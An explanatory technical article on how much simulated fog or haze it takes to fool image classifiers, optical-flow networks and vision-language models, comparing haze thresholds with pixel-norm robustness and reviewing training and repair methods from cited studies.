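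### The label of a blank picture

The formula contains g(C), which does not depend on the picture. As fog thickens, every picture ends at the same solid colour C, so the label a network gives to that colour affects all its thresholds.

In *DeepCert*, both convolutional networks labelled the solid colour as one speed sign, which made that sign largely immune to haze. Paterson and colleagues call it class 1, which is the 50 km/h sign if the numbering from 0 follows their list of signs. A network that gave every picture this label would be right on 750 of the 4,110 test pictures, or 18%. The lack of a threshold for these signs is therefore poor evidence that the networks can recognise them through haze. The 50 km/h sign was also the most common in the training set, with 2,010 pictures, which may be why the networks default to it, though nobody tested this.

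Part of the rule carries over to deep networks, because their scores also change continuously as the haze thickens. If a network labels the clear picture correctly and the solid colour wrongly, its margin must pass through zero at some density, so a fooling threshold exists. A linear classifier that labels both correctly is also correct at every density in between, but a deep network may not be. Reporting the label of the solid colour takes one extra run per network and identifies the pictures whose apparent robustness needs further checking.

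### Bent boundaries

A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear along a straight line of images. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) defines the number of pieces as the smallest number of intervals on which the output is linear. This number limits how often the label can change, because the score difference between two given labels can cross zero at most once on each piece. A haze path with R pieces therefore has at most R such crossings.

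The limit is very loose in practice. The networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured had thousands of pieces between a photograph and a black image, whereas the *DeepCert* truck image on which the halving search failed has only three known crossings.

The network's return to the label "truck" in thicker haze shows that the boundary of the "truck" region bends. In a linear classifier, the images with a given label form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. Here, the truck gets the label "truck" at densities of 0.05 and 0.18 but "automobile" at 0.1, which is on the line between them, so the region is not convex. The threshold of 0.0723 alone would have been compatible with a flat boundary, so detecting the bend required testing thicker haze after the first error. The path still doesn't show whether the "automobile" stretch is a thin sliver or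 the edge of a large region.

Bends also make it risky to predict a threshold from how fast the margin falls in the thinnest haze. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed lines from pictures to versions altered by the fast gradient sign method, which changes a picture far less than most fog does. The gradients along these lines differed from the gradient at the start by more than 250% on average, whereas they would all be the same if the network were linear over that distance. For an ordinarily trained digit network, the line towards the adversarial image typically crossed 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

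### Haze thresholds against pixel thresholds

Paterson and colleagues used formal verification to find both kinds of minimum for six pictures of one speed sign on two small plain networks, 1A and 1B.

| Picture | 1A: ℓ∞ | 1B: ℓ∞ | 1A: haze | 1B: haze | More robust by ℓ∞ | More robust in haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 | 1B | 1A |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 | Tie | 1A |
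| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 | Tie | 1B |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 | 1B | 1A |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 | Tie | 1A |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 | Tie | 1B |

The measures rank the networks in opposite orders for pictures 4 and 52. For the other four, the ℓ∞ values are equal but the haze thresholds differ. The largest gap is for picture 114. If that sign is 20 m away, 1B misreads it when visibility drops to about 235 m, while 1A reads it down to about 100 m. (Paterson and colleagues describe picture 52 the wrong way round in their text, with 1A ahead by pixel norm and 1B ahead in haze.)

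The ties may reflect the search more than the networks. Every value in the table is consistent with an odd multiple of 1/512, which a halving search tests at its ninth step. If the values arose this way, each true minimum lies within about 0.002 of the printed one. That hardly matters for a haze threshold of 0.451, but an ℓ∞ value printed as 0.002 could be anything from almost 0 to 0.004, so the two networks' ℓ∞ minimums for picture 114 might differ severalfold. The order in pictures 4 and 52 should still be right, but the differences could be much smaller or larger than they look.

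Within each network, the two measures roughly agree about which pictures are robust. For network 1A, the two pictures with the smallest ℓ∞ values have an average haze threshold of 0.54, the next two 0.71 and the last two 0.76. Network 1B shows a similar rise.

The linear formulas suggest why the measures might agree across pictures but not across networks. The smallest ℓ∞ change that fools a linear classifier is g(x) divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. A picture with a larger g(x) therefore has both a larger ℓ∞ minimum and a higher haze threshold. But networks also differ in their weights and in g(C), and these can vary separately. Two linear classifiers can reproduce the values for picture 4:

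| Classifier | g(x) | Sum of absolute weights | g(C) | ℓ∞ minimum | Haze threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1A | 2 | 1,000 | −1.21 | 0.002 | 0.623 |
| Like 1B | 2 | 333 | −1.81 | 0.006 | 0.525 |

The classifier that resembles 1A has steeper scores, so tiny coordinated changes fool it more easily, but it is less wrong about a blank picture. Nobody has checked whether this explains the difference between the real networks. Paterson and colleagues chose the six pictures from 30, perhaps to show the disagreement, so the table cannot be used to estimate how common reversals are.

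### Weather and pixel attacks on motion estimates

*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) compares more networks. It attacks six optical flow networks, which estimate how each point in a scene moves between two video frames, with simulated weather and with ordinary pixel perturbations. These networks output motion instead of labels, so they have no decision boundary in the sense used here, but the results can still show whether the networks more robust to small pixel changes are also more robust to weather.

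The weather consists of particles placed in the three-dimensional scenes of *Sintel*, an animated film. A snowflake disappears behind nearer objects and moves consistently from one frame to the next. The search starts from random weather and adjusts the particles' positions, colours and transparencies over 750 steps to push the network's prediction toward zero motion, with a penalty for moving particles far from where they started. Snow uses 3,000 small particles, and fog uses 60 large, faint clouds that stay fixed in the scene.

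The table shows how many pixels the average motion estimate moved when the researchers altered the frames. Lower numbers mean a more robust network. The fog figures come from a smaller set of 115 frame pairs, so they can be compared with one another but not with the other rows.

| Attack | FlowNet2 | FlowNetCRobust | SpyNet | RAFT | GMA | FlowFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFA (pixel, ℓ2) | 11.77 | 13.82 | 7.83 | 12.96 | 12.83 | 14.68 |
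| I-FGSM (pixel, ℓ∞) | 7.58 | 13.69 | 5.07 | 11.07 | 11.40 | 12.35 |
| Tuned snow | 16.83 | 16.28 | 9.94 | 10.32 | 9.85 | 7.10 |
| Tuned fog | 2.32 | 3.37 | 2.28 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

FlowFormer was the least robust network under PCFA but the most robust in snow, while FlowNet2 was second best under PCFA and worst in snow. Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that networks robust to pixel attacks are particularly vulnerable to adversarial weather.

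That claim is stronger than the figures support. SpyNet was the most robust to both pixel attacks and did about as well in snow as RAFT and GMA, while FlowNetCRobust did badly throughout. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between robustness to PCFA and robustness to snow is about −0.3, where −1 would be a complete reversal and 0 no relation. With only six networks, that value could easily arise by chance. The safer conclusion is that pixel robustness did not predict weather robustness.

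According to the researchers, RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer estimate motion finely enough to pick out single snowflakes, which confines the errors to the flakes, while the less accurate networks spread a flake's motion over the area around it. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022), by the same researchers, reported this pattern for three of the networks. They base the explanation on inspecting the estimated motion, where the flakes show up as small circles. The explanation is plausible for snow and rain, but it doesn't carry over directly to smooth fog or to classifiers.

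Fog was by far the weakest of the weather attacks. The researchers measured random fog only on different frames from the tuned fog, so their results don't show how much the tuning added. The search could also adjust only about 300 values for fog, compared with 24,000 for snow, counting colour as one value.

Schmalfuss and colleagues then retrained RAFT with random snow in half of one set of training frames. Its error under tuned snow fell from 9.93 to 3.76, and under tuned rain from 8.02 to 5.96. Its error under tuned fog rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.93, and reached 1.04 when all the frames in that set had snow. Random fog had about the same effect on all three versions of the network. Learning to handle falling particles evidently didn't help it with fog.

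*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, tested more networks and used weather that was not optimized to fool them. It applied 20 kinds of image corruption to rendered video, including fog generated with the scattering law. It adjusted their severity to give an SSIM of about 0.7 for most corruptions and about 0.2 for noise. Of the nine optical-flow networks, FlowNet2 was the most robust to noise, but rain shifted its estimates by 63.7 pixels, more than for any other network.

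The striking reversal seen in rain and snow was much milder in fog. FlowNet2's estimates shifted by 1.74 pixels, slightly less than RAFT's 1.97, although RAFT was the worst of the nine networks in noise. GMA, which ranked in the middle for noise, shifted by only 0.84 pixels. The rank correlation between noise and fog across the nine networks is again about −0.3.

### Boundary distance and the number of free settings

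In both the linear example and the *DeepCert* table, the boundary is very close in some directions and far away along the haze path. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, infer that boundaries are typically close in a few directions and farther away in most, because tiny computed changes fool networks but random noise mostly does not.

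*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) calculates how much larger a change must be to fool a classifier when the change is restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace, which contains every combination of m randomly chosen directions. For an image made up of d numbers, the smallest fooling change in that subspace is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one without this restriction.

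For a linear classifier, only the part of w that lies within the subspace can reduce g. A random subspace with m of the d dimensions contains on average m/d of the squared length of w, and so about √(m/d) of its length. The distance to the boundary is g(x) divided by the available length of w, so it grows by a factor of about √(d/m). For a 224-by-224 colour picture, d is 150,528, which gives the following distances.

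| Free directions | Distance to the boundary, as a multiple of the shortest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 49 | 55 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 |
| 150,528 (all) | 1 |

The actual distance varies a lot between random subspaces when there are few free directions, but it is usually close to the value in the table when there are 250 or more.

Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to boundaries that curve gently enough. They measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying on one side of it. If changes are limited to 1% of the dimensions, this radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Allowing fewer dimensions requires a flatter boundary, because the change must be larger to reach it.

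They tested the rule on four networks that classify digits or photographs, searching random subspaces for the smallest change to each of 1,000 pictures that would fool the network. When the subspace had between a hundredth and a quarter of the full number of dimensions, the average distance was always within 10% of the prediction. The agreement is impressive, but the measured and predicted distances both relied on an approximate search like DeepFool, and none of the tests used as few directions as uniform haze does.

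The rule applies to random directions, and fog is not random. Fawzi and colleagues tested one structured subspace, made of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had one dimension for every 228 in the picture, so the rule predicts a distance to the decision boundary about 15 times the shortest one. They found a combination of words too faint for a viewer to see that made the network classify the picture as "Pineapple". They suggest that the rule roughly holds when a structured subspace is statistically similar to a random one, but a single picture is weak evidence for that.

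### Whether the rule explains patterned fog

In Gao and colleagues' AdvHaze study, haze with two global settings fooled each of four networks on less than 10% of photographs, while smoothly varying haze fooled each on more than 96%. The subspace rule predicts an increase, because for changes of equal ℓ2 length, the best combination of m random directions lowers the margin by an amount proportional to √m. Going from two settings to 98, as with two 7-by-7 maps, would lower the margin about seven times as much.

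Whether that is enough depends on how far the photographs are from the boundary. If, for illustration, their distances along the best available direction were spread evenly, a network fooled on 5% of photographs would need changes 20 times as effective to be fooled on nearly all of them. That would take about 800 independent settings. Gao and colleagues' blurred maps may well have that many, but nobody has counted. Their results don't test the rule, because almost any large jump in the share of photographs fooled would fit some plausible number of settings.

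Rotations and shifts offer a slightly better test, because the number of settings is known. The earlier table from *Geometric robustness of deep networks* gives Manitest's smallest fooling distance as 1.54 with two settings. The rule predicts 1.26 with three settings and 1.09 with four. The measured distances were about 1.33 and 1.25, so adding settings reduced the distance, but by less than the rule predicts. This isn't surprising, because rotations move images along a curved path and are far from random. For fog, the distances could be larger or smaller than the rule predicts.

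There are at least three other explanations for the jump. One is that uniform haze is unusually harmless. Photographs vary widely in brightness and contrast, so networks may learn to ignore uniform changes in both. The two-setting search would then be confined to some of the least useful directions for fooling the network, and any non-uniform pattern would do better.

Unlike uniform haze, patterned haze can also fade one part of an object while leaving the rest clear, or create an edge where the scene has none. A network might mistake such an edge for part of an object. Under this explanation, what the added settings do to the picture would matter more than how many there are.

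The search itself may account for some of the difference, as it probably did in the snow studies. In 2022, Schmalfuss and colleagues found that adjusting only the transparency of 3,000 snowflakes brought GMA's motion estimate just 0.27 pixels closer to the target of no motion, compared with 6.49 pixels when they adjusted the flakes' positions in the first frame. In the 2023 study, they used steps 100 times larger for transparency than for position. Adjusting the positions then added only 1.1 to 2.8 times as much error as adjusting the transparencies, depending on the network. The earlier search had probably barely changed the transparencies, which would explain why they had so little effect.

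An experiment could separate these explanations by finding the smallest change that fools the classifier on the same pictures, using smooth fog maps with 2, 8, 32, 128 and 512 settings and random subspaces of equal size. If only the number of settings, m, matters, both sets of distances should shrink in proportion to 1/√m and roughly coincide. If fog patterns are especially harmful, their distances should be shorter than the random ones at every size. If only uniform haze is special, the fog distances should drop sharply as soon as the density can vary across the picture, and then follow the random ones.

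### What a single threshold leaves open

A threshold locates one point on the boundary, and many different boundaries pass through that point. For a 32-by-32 colour picture, w has 3,072 components, and the haze threshold constrains only the one along the path from the picture to the solid colour. It doesn't constrain the other 3,071, which determine how close the boundary comes in every other direction.

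A network that no fog density can fool on one picture may still misread other foggy pictures. Sotoudeh and Thakur corrected a digit network that was 96.5% accurate on clean digits but only 20% accurate at the foggy ends of 100 lines from clean to foggy digits. They changed the weights of a single layer so that the network provably gave the right label at every point on those lines. On 10,000 other foggy digits, however, accuracy rose from 19.5% to only 65.5%.

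A second threshold for the same picture would reveal more about the boundary's shape. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* distinguishes the smallest transformation that fools a network from the size at which random transformations fool it half the time. For patterned fog, these are a worst-pattern threshold and a random-pattern threshold. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.20 in mean density for one network, and 0.15 and 0.70 for another. Both networks have the same minimal perturbation, but the dangerous patterns are rare for the second, so a driver in natural fog would be much safer with it.

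A threshold also doesn't reveal what caused the error. Uniform haze shifts brightness and reduces contrast at the same time, and either change could be responsible. To separate them, let M be a solid picture in the clear picture's own average colour. Haze of that colour reduces contrast without changing the average brightness. For a linear classifier, the total effect of haze splits exactly into two parts:

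g(C) − g(x) = [g(M) − g(x)] + [g(C) − g(M)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing all contrast, and the second is the effect of the brightness shift. With g(x) = 2 and g(C) = −1, as before, the threshold is 0.67. If g(M) = 1.8, loss of contrast accounts for only 0.2 of the total fall of 3, and haze in the average colour would never fool the classifier. If g(M) = −0.8, loss of contrast accounts for 2.8, and haze in the average colour would fool the classifier at a density of about 0.71. Both classifiers have the same threshold in the original haze, but the brightness shift causes most of the fall in the first and loss of contrast causes most of it in the second.

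The split is not exact for a deep network, but comparing the network's thresholds in the two hazes could still help an engineer choose a remedy. Correcting the camera's exposure might fix an error due to brightness, but it wouldn't restore lost contrast.

A method called integrated gradients can also show which pixels contributed most to a change in the output between two images. It multiplies each pixel's total change by the average slope of the output with respect to that pixel along the straight line between the images. The results add up to the total change in the output. Sotoudeh and Thakur used their ExactLine method to compute these values exactly on lines between CIFAR10 pictures and a black image. The usual estimates, based on samples along the line, were off by 24% to 45% on average.

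The same calculation works for uniform haze of any colour. If the haze stopped at the fooling threshold, where the margin is zero, the calculation would divide the whole original margin among the pixels. On a speed sign, this could show whether the error came from the numeral or the background, but not why those pixels mattered. A pixel on the edge of a "3" might contribute because the edge faded or because the area became paler. Telling these apart requires a comparison such as the one between the two haze colours.

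## How training changes the smallest fooling fog

Training a network on foggy pictures works well for the kind of fog used in training. It is much less clear that it raises fooling thresholds in other kinds of fog, and some methods meant to make networks robust make them worse in fog. Most studies of training measure accuracy in fog of fixed strength instead of thresholds, but a network that labels more pictures correctly at a given density usually has more pictures with thresholds above that density.

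### Retraining on generated fog

Machiraju and Balasubramanian also added their misleading fog to each training picture, trained their two steering networks on the results, and measured how far the steering angle shifted on foggy versions of the test pictures. The table gives the mean shift in radians, with its standard deviation.

| Steering network | Trained on clear pictures | Trained on foggy pictures |
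|---|---|---|
| AutoPilot | 1.81 ± 1.03 | 0.17 ± 0.4 |
| Comma AI | 1.88 ± 0.84 | 0.20 ± 0.7 |

This is a large improvement. AutoPilot's remaining shift is smaller than its typical error on clear test pictures before retraining, about 0.21 radians. But some dangerous failures may remain despite the lower averages. Comma AI's standard deviation is more than three times its mean, which could happen if its angle stayed the same on 92% of pictures and shifted by about 2.6 radians on the rest.

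The same method generated the fog for training and testing, so the steering networks may have learned to handle that method's particular textures. The researchers also don't report training a new fog-adding network against the retrained steering networks. If they reused the old one, its fog targeted weaknesses that retraining may have removed, and a new fog-adding network might find others.

A small shift doesn't prove good steering either, since a network that always steered straight ahead would have a shift of zero. The study doesn't report the retrained networks' errors relative to a human driver, in fog and in clear air, which would be needed to rule this out. It also didn't test the retrained networks in real fog, where the benefit of retraining may not carry over. Training on formula fog gave Mohamed and Huang's object detectors no advantage on photographs of real fog.

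### Training against tuned fog

Kang and colleagues avoided the problem of outdated fog by tuning new fog against the network throughout training. Their attack adjusts all the random amounts in the diamond-square algorithm to raise the network's score for a randomly chosen wrong label. Each point of the fog map is a weighted sum of these amounts, so the attack can use gradients to find how changing any of them would affect the network's scores.

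To train a network, the researchers ran 10 steps of this attack on each batch of pictures, with a random strength up to some maximum, and updated the weights using only the foggy pictures. They tested it with 200 steps. At the weakest of six test strengths, the best network trained this way labelled 85.8% of pictures correctly, about as many as an ordinary network did in clear air (86.7%). At the greatest strength, the best network labelled 64.7% correctly.

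The study scores other networks relative to these results. A network scores 100 in tuned fog if its total accuracy over the six strengths equals that of the best fog-trained networks, which averaged 75%. Multiplying each score by 75% gives the approximate accuracies in the last column.

| Network and training | Score in tuned fog | Approximate mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 15.8 | 12% |
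| ResNet-50, pictures repainted in other styles | 16.2 | 12% |
| ResNet-50, noise added to small patches | 23.9 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 28.6 | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101, ordinary | 14.1 | 11% |
| ResNeXt-101, about a billion pictures | 26.2 | 20% |

AugMix, which blends several simple random alterations of each training picture, nearly doubled ResNet-50's accuracy in tuned fog, though none of the alterations add fog or noise. Training on about a billion pictures had a similar effect on ResNeXt-101. Both networks were still far less accurate in tuned fog than networks trained on it.

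Training against pixel attacks was more disappointing. With ℓ2 attacks, the best network's average score over six unfamiliar attacks rose from 14.0 to 50.7, but Kang and colleagues write that individual scores improved substantially "against all attacks other than Fog". Training against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9.

The study's 2023 revision expands the collection to nineteen attacks but leaves fog out of the eight used for the main score, so it doesn't settle whether newer networks do better in tuned fog. It does show that pixel training helps with tuned snow. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of snowy pictures correctly, while versions trained against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks reached 15.4% and 15.6%.

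The revision also reports less favourable results for augmentation, which alters training pictures at random. Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a second augmentation method averaged only 1.8% accuracy over the eight attacks, compared with 1.0% to 1.6% for an ordinary one. Combining augmentation with training against pixel attacks worked better. On CIFAR-10, adding the PixMix augmentation to ℓ∞ training raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1%, while PixMix alone reached 15.0%. The combination might also avoid the harm that pixel training can do in fog, but these scores don't measure that.

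### Why noise training can hurt in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for this difference between kinds of weather. Fourier analysis represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and make up its broad areas of light and dark. High-frequency waves make up fine detail, such as texture and sharp edges.

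Fog mostly changes the low frequencies. Uniform haze adds ε(C − x) to a picture x, a constant minus a faint copy of the picture. Natural pictures consist mainly of low frequencies, so the change does too. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so much more of it is fine detail.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels for each kind of damage. Shot noise is grain like that in photographs taken in poor light.

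| Training | Clear | Fog | Low contrast | Shot noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 67.7% |
| Random noise added | 93.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 92.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 87.3% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
| On 12 other kinds of damage | 95.5% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 78.3% |

Noise training and pixel-attack training both improved accuracy in noise and reduced it in fog. Pixel-attack training also reduced accuracy on clear pictures, which explains only part of its loss in fog. Fog lowered that network's accuracy by 15 percentage points from its level on clear pictures, compared with 6 for the ordinary network. Yin and colleagues conclude that both methods teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns, which fog alters.

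They supported this by adding single waves to the pictures. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. Pixel attacks on the network trained against them also produced mostly low-frequency changes, whereas attacks on the ordinary network produced changes spread across all frequencies. Training against pixel attacks therefore seems to move the decision boundary farther away mainly in directions that change fine detail, so its nearest parts lie in directions that look more like fog.

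Yin and colleagues tried the simple remedy this suggests, training on low-frequency noise, and it made the network worse in fog at every level of severity. They used "fog noise", random noise that matches the typical strength of fog at every frequency.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

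The network trained on fog noise made about as many errors in the mildest fog as the ordinary network did at the fourth level. Yet it had become more robust to individual low-frequency waves, so frequency alone can't explain its errors in fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because these carry most of the information in natural pictures.

Loss of contrast may be another reason. Fog reduces the contrast of the original image, while noise with the same frequencies adds random blotches but leaves that contrast unchanged. A network trained on noise may learn to ignore faint differences between areas. If it ignores differences below 0.1, for instance, fog with a density of 0.8 would hide a digit that differs from its background by 0.4, because the difference would shrink to 0.08. This would also explain why noise training did even more harm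 in the low-contrast test than in fog.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) attributes the negative result to the perturbations destroying the normal statistics of natural images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports a more encouraging result, that adding wave patterns to a varied mix of augmentations made a network much less sensitive to waves of all frequencies. But training with fog noise also made a network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, and that network did worse in fog, so lower sensitivity to waves is weak evidence of a higher fog threshold.

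AutoAugment did better in fog than any other method in the CIFAR-10 table. It applies image transformations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 65.3%, while noise training lowered it to 47.4%.

Variety alone doesn't guarantee such a gain. In the row for 12 other kinds of damage, the network had trained on every kind of damage in the test that the researchers could add to training pictures, except the one being tested. When fog was the one left out, accuracy was only 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training, even though the training pictures included changes in brightness and contrast. Similarly, learning to handle snow didn't help Schmalfuss and colleagues' optical-flow network in fog.

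Yin and colleagues also got mixed results when they filtered the very lowest frequencies, including the average brightness, out of the training pictures. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy in fog to 64.6%, close to AutoAugment's result, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 88.1%. Removing the average brightness cancels the brightness shift that uniform haze causes, but it can't restore the lost contrast.

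### Vision-language models in fog

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 42 kinds of image damage at three levels of severity. On clear pictures, the nine models in its main comparison answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly on MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on seeing the picture.

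The study doesn't give separate accuracies for fog, but it lists the five most harmful kinds of damage for each model at each level, and fog is never among them. Fog therefore lowers accuracy by at most the smallest loss on each list. The table gives the highest such limit among the nine models.

| Level | Fog opacity setting | Greatest possible loss of accuracy on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 2.8 points |
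| Middle | 0.6 | 7.3 points |
| High | 1.0 | 12.7 points |

For the most accurate model, Qwen3-VL-30B, the limit at the high level is 5.7 points. Removing the picture altogether lowered the models' scores by 44 to 51 points, so an opacity of 1.0 evidently doesn't mean a solid sheet of fog, and these opacity settings can't be read as the fog density ε.

The results fit the pattern for ordinary training in the CIFAR-10 table, where noise did more harm than fog. High-level shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and was among the five most harmful kinds of damage for several models. The comparison is rough, because nobody matched the strength of the noise to that of the fog. Many of the questions may also need less detail than reading a speed sign.

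We can infer little from random fog of this kind about the least fog that could fool the same models. In Hu, Chen and colleagues' 2026 study, tuned rain lowered the accuracy of four CLIP-type models by 39 to 62 points, even though these models also learn from very large collections of pictures. A comparable test with tuned fog would show whether large-scale training has moved the boundary in the worst directions or only in typical ones.

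Saxena and colleagues also checked whether more severe damage always did more harm. In 30% of the combinations of model and damage on MMBench, accuracy fell more at one severity level than at the next level up. This resembles the recoveries in thicker fog that can mislead a halving search, but the 30% probably overstates the problem, because the test used 869 questions and a difference of one answer (0.12 percentage points) counted as a reversal.

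Changes in average accuracy also understate how many answers changed. Across all kinds of damage at the high level, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% went from wrong to right. A search for fooling thresholds would count only the first group.

### How strong the training examples should be

A minimal perturbation marks the exact place where the network first goes wrong. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (2016), Rozsa, Rudd and Boult argued for training on examples somewhat past this boundary rather than right at it, so that training moves the boundary further.

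They tested the idea on handwritten digits. For each digit and each of the nine wrong labels, they computed a direction of change that favoured that label, then searched along it for the smallest change that fooled the network. They made one set of training examples with these smallest changes and another with changes 5% larger.

| Training examples | Error on ordinary digits | Error on altered digits |
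|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.94% | 64.2% |
| Smallest change in each direction | 0.68% | 21.1% |
| Changes 5% larger | 0.67% | 14.9% |

On ordinary digits, the difference between the last two rows is about one picture in 10,000, well within the variation between training runs. The gain on altered digits is larger, but the test may have favoured the larger changes because two of its 14 types of altered digit were 5% or 10% past the smallest change.

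A second experiment by Rozsa and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They aligned each training example with its original digit, measured the similarity between the two with SSIM, grouped the examples by similarity, and trained a separate network on each group.

| Similarity to the original | Error on ordinary digits | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 2.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
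| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.8% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.1% | 13.9% |

Training on the examples closest to the originals gave the least protection against altered digits. Training on those furthest away more than doubled the error on ordinary digits compared with a network that had no extra training. Examples in between worked best, though the best distance depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error.

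Kang and colleagues' later results also support training at moderate strength. Raising the limit on ℓ∞ changes during training from 1 to 4 (on a scale of 0 to 255) increased the average score against unfamiliar attacks from 30.7 to 42.3. At a limit of 32, the score fell to 31.8, and accuracy on clear pictures had dropped from 86.2% to 70.8%. They also found that varying the strength at random during training improved performance against weaker attacks.

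None of these comparisons used fog, but the same reasoning applies to it. Suppose a network first misreads a sign at a fog density of 0.5, while people can read it up to 0.85. Training only at 0.5 might raise the network's threshold only slightly, so many rounds of training would be needed. Training only at 0.85 could leave errors at lower densities. Training at random densities between 0 and 0.85 would cover the whole range, and stopping at 0.85 would exclude images whose labels the network could only guess.

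### Repairing a network along a line of fog

Retraining doesn't guarantee that a network will correctly classify even the pictures used to retrain it. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead repaired their digit network by finding the smallest change to one layer's weights that guarantees correct classification along the chosen lines.

The earlier sign example, with a margin built from two ReLU units, shows the principle. The network misreads the sign at densities between 0.20 and 0.25 and again above 0.60. Suppose a repair must make it correct at every density from 0 to 0.6. The margin is a straight line between the densities where a unit switches on, so it is enough to make it positive at those densities and at both ends of the range. Adding 0.1 to the score of the correct label does this:

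| Density | 0 | 0.225 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Margin after | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Checking four densities therefore proves the result for every density between them, and the fooling threshold rises from 0.20 to about 0.67. But the repair also adds 0.1 to that label's score for every other picture. If the label is "30", the network will now misread any 50 sign that it previously classified correctly but scored less than 0.1 higher for "50" than for "30".

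Repairing an earlier layer is harder because its weights determine both the values it passes on and which later units switch on. Changing a weight can therefore move the fog densities that need checking, which makes finding the smallest repair infeasible in practice.

Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second copy computes the output using those on-off settings. The repair changes only the second copy, so the switching points stay fixed and the output depends linearly on the weights of whichever layer is under repair. Finding the smallest change then becomes a linear program, which existing software solves efficiently. The repaired network has to run both copies, which roughly doubles the computation.

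The guarantee covers only the blended images on the chosen lines, and the repaired digit network still misclassified about a third of other foggy digits.

The guarantee also does not cover accuracy on clear pictures. The repair makes the smallest change to the weights, measured by the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm, but even a small change in weights can alter the label of a picture close to the boundary. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their repairs avoided significant losses of accuracy on such pictures in their experiments. An engineer would still have to measure accuracy on clear pictures after each repair, or add some of them to the list that the repaired network must label correctly.
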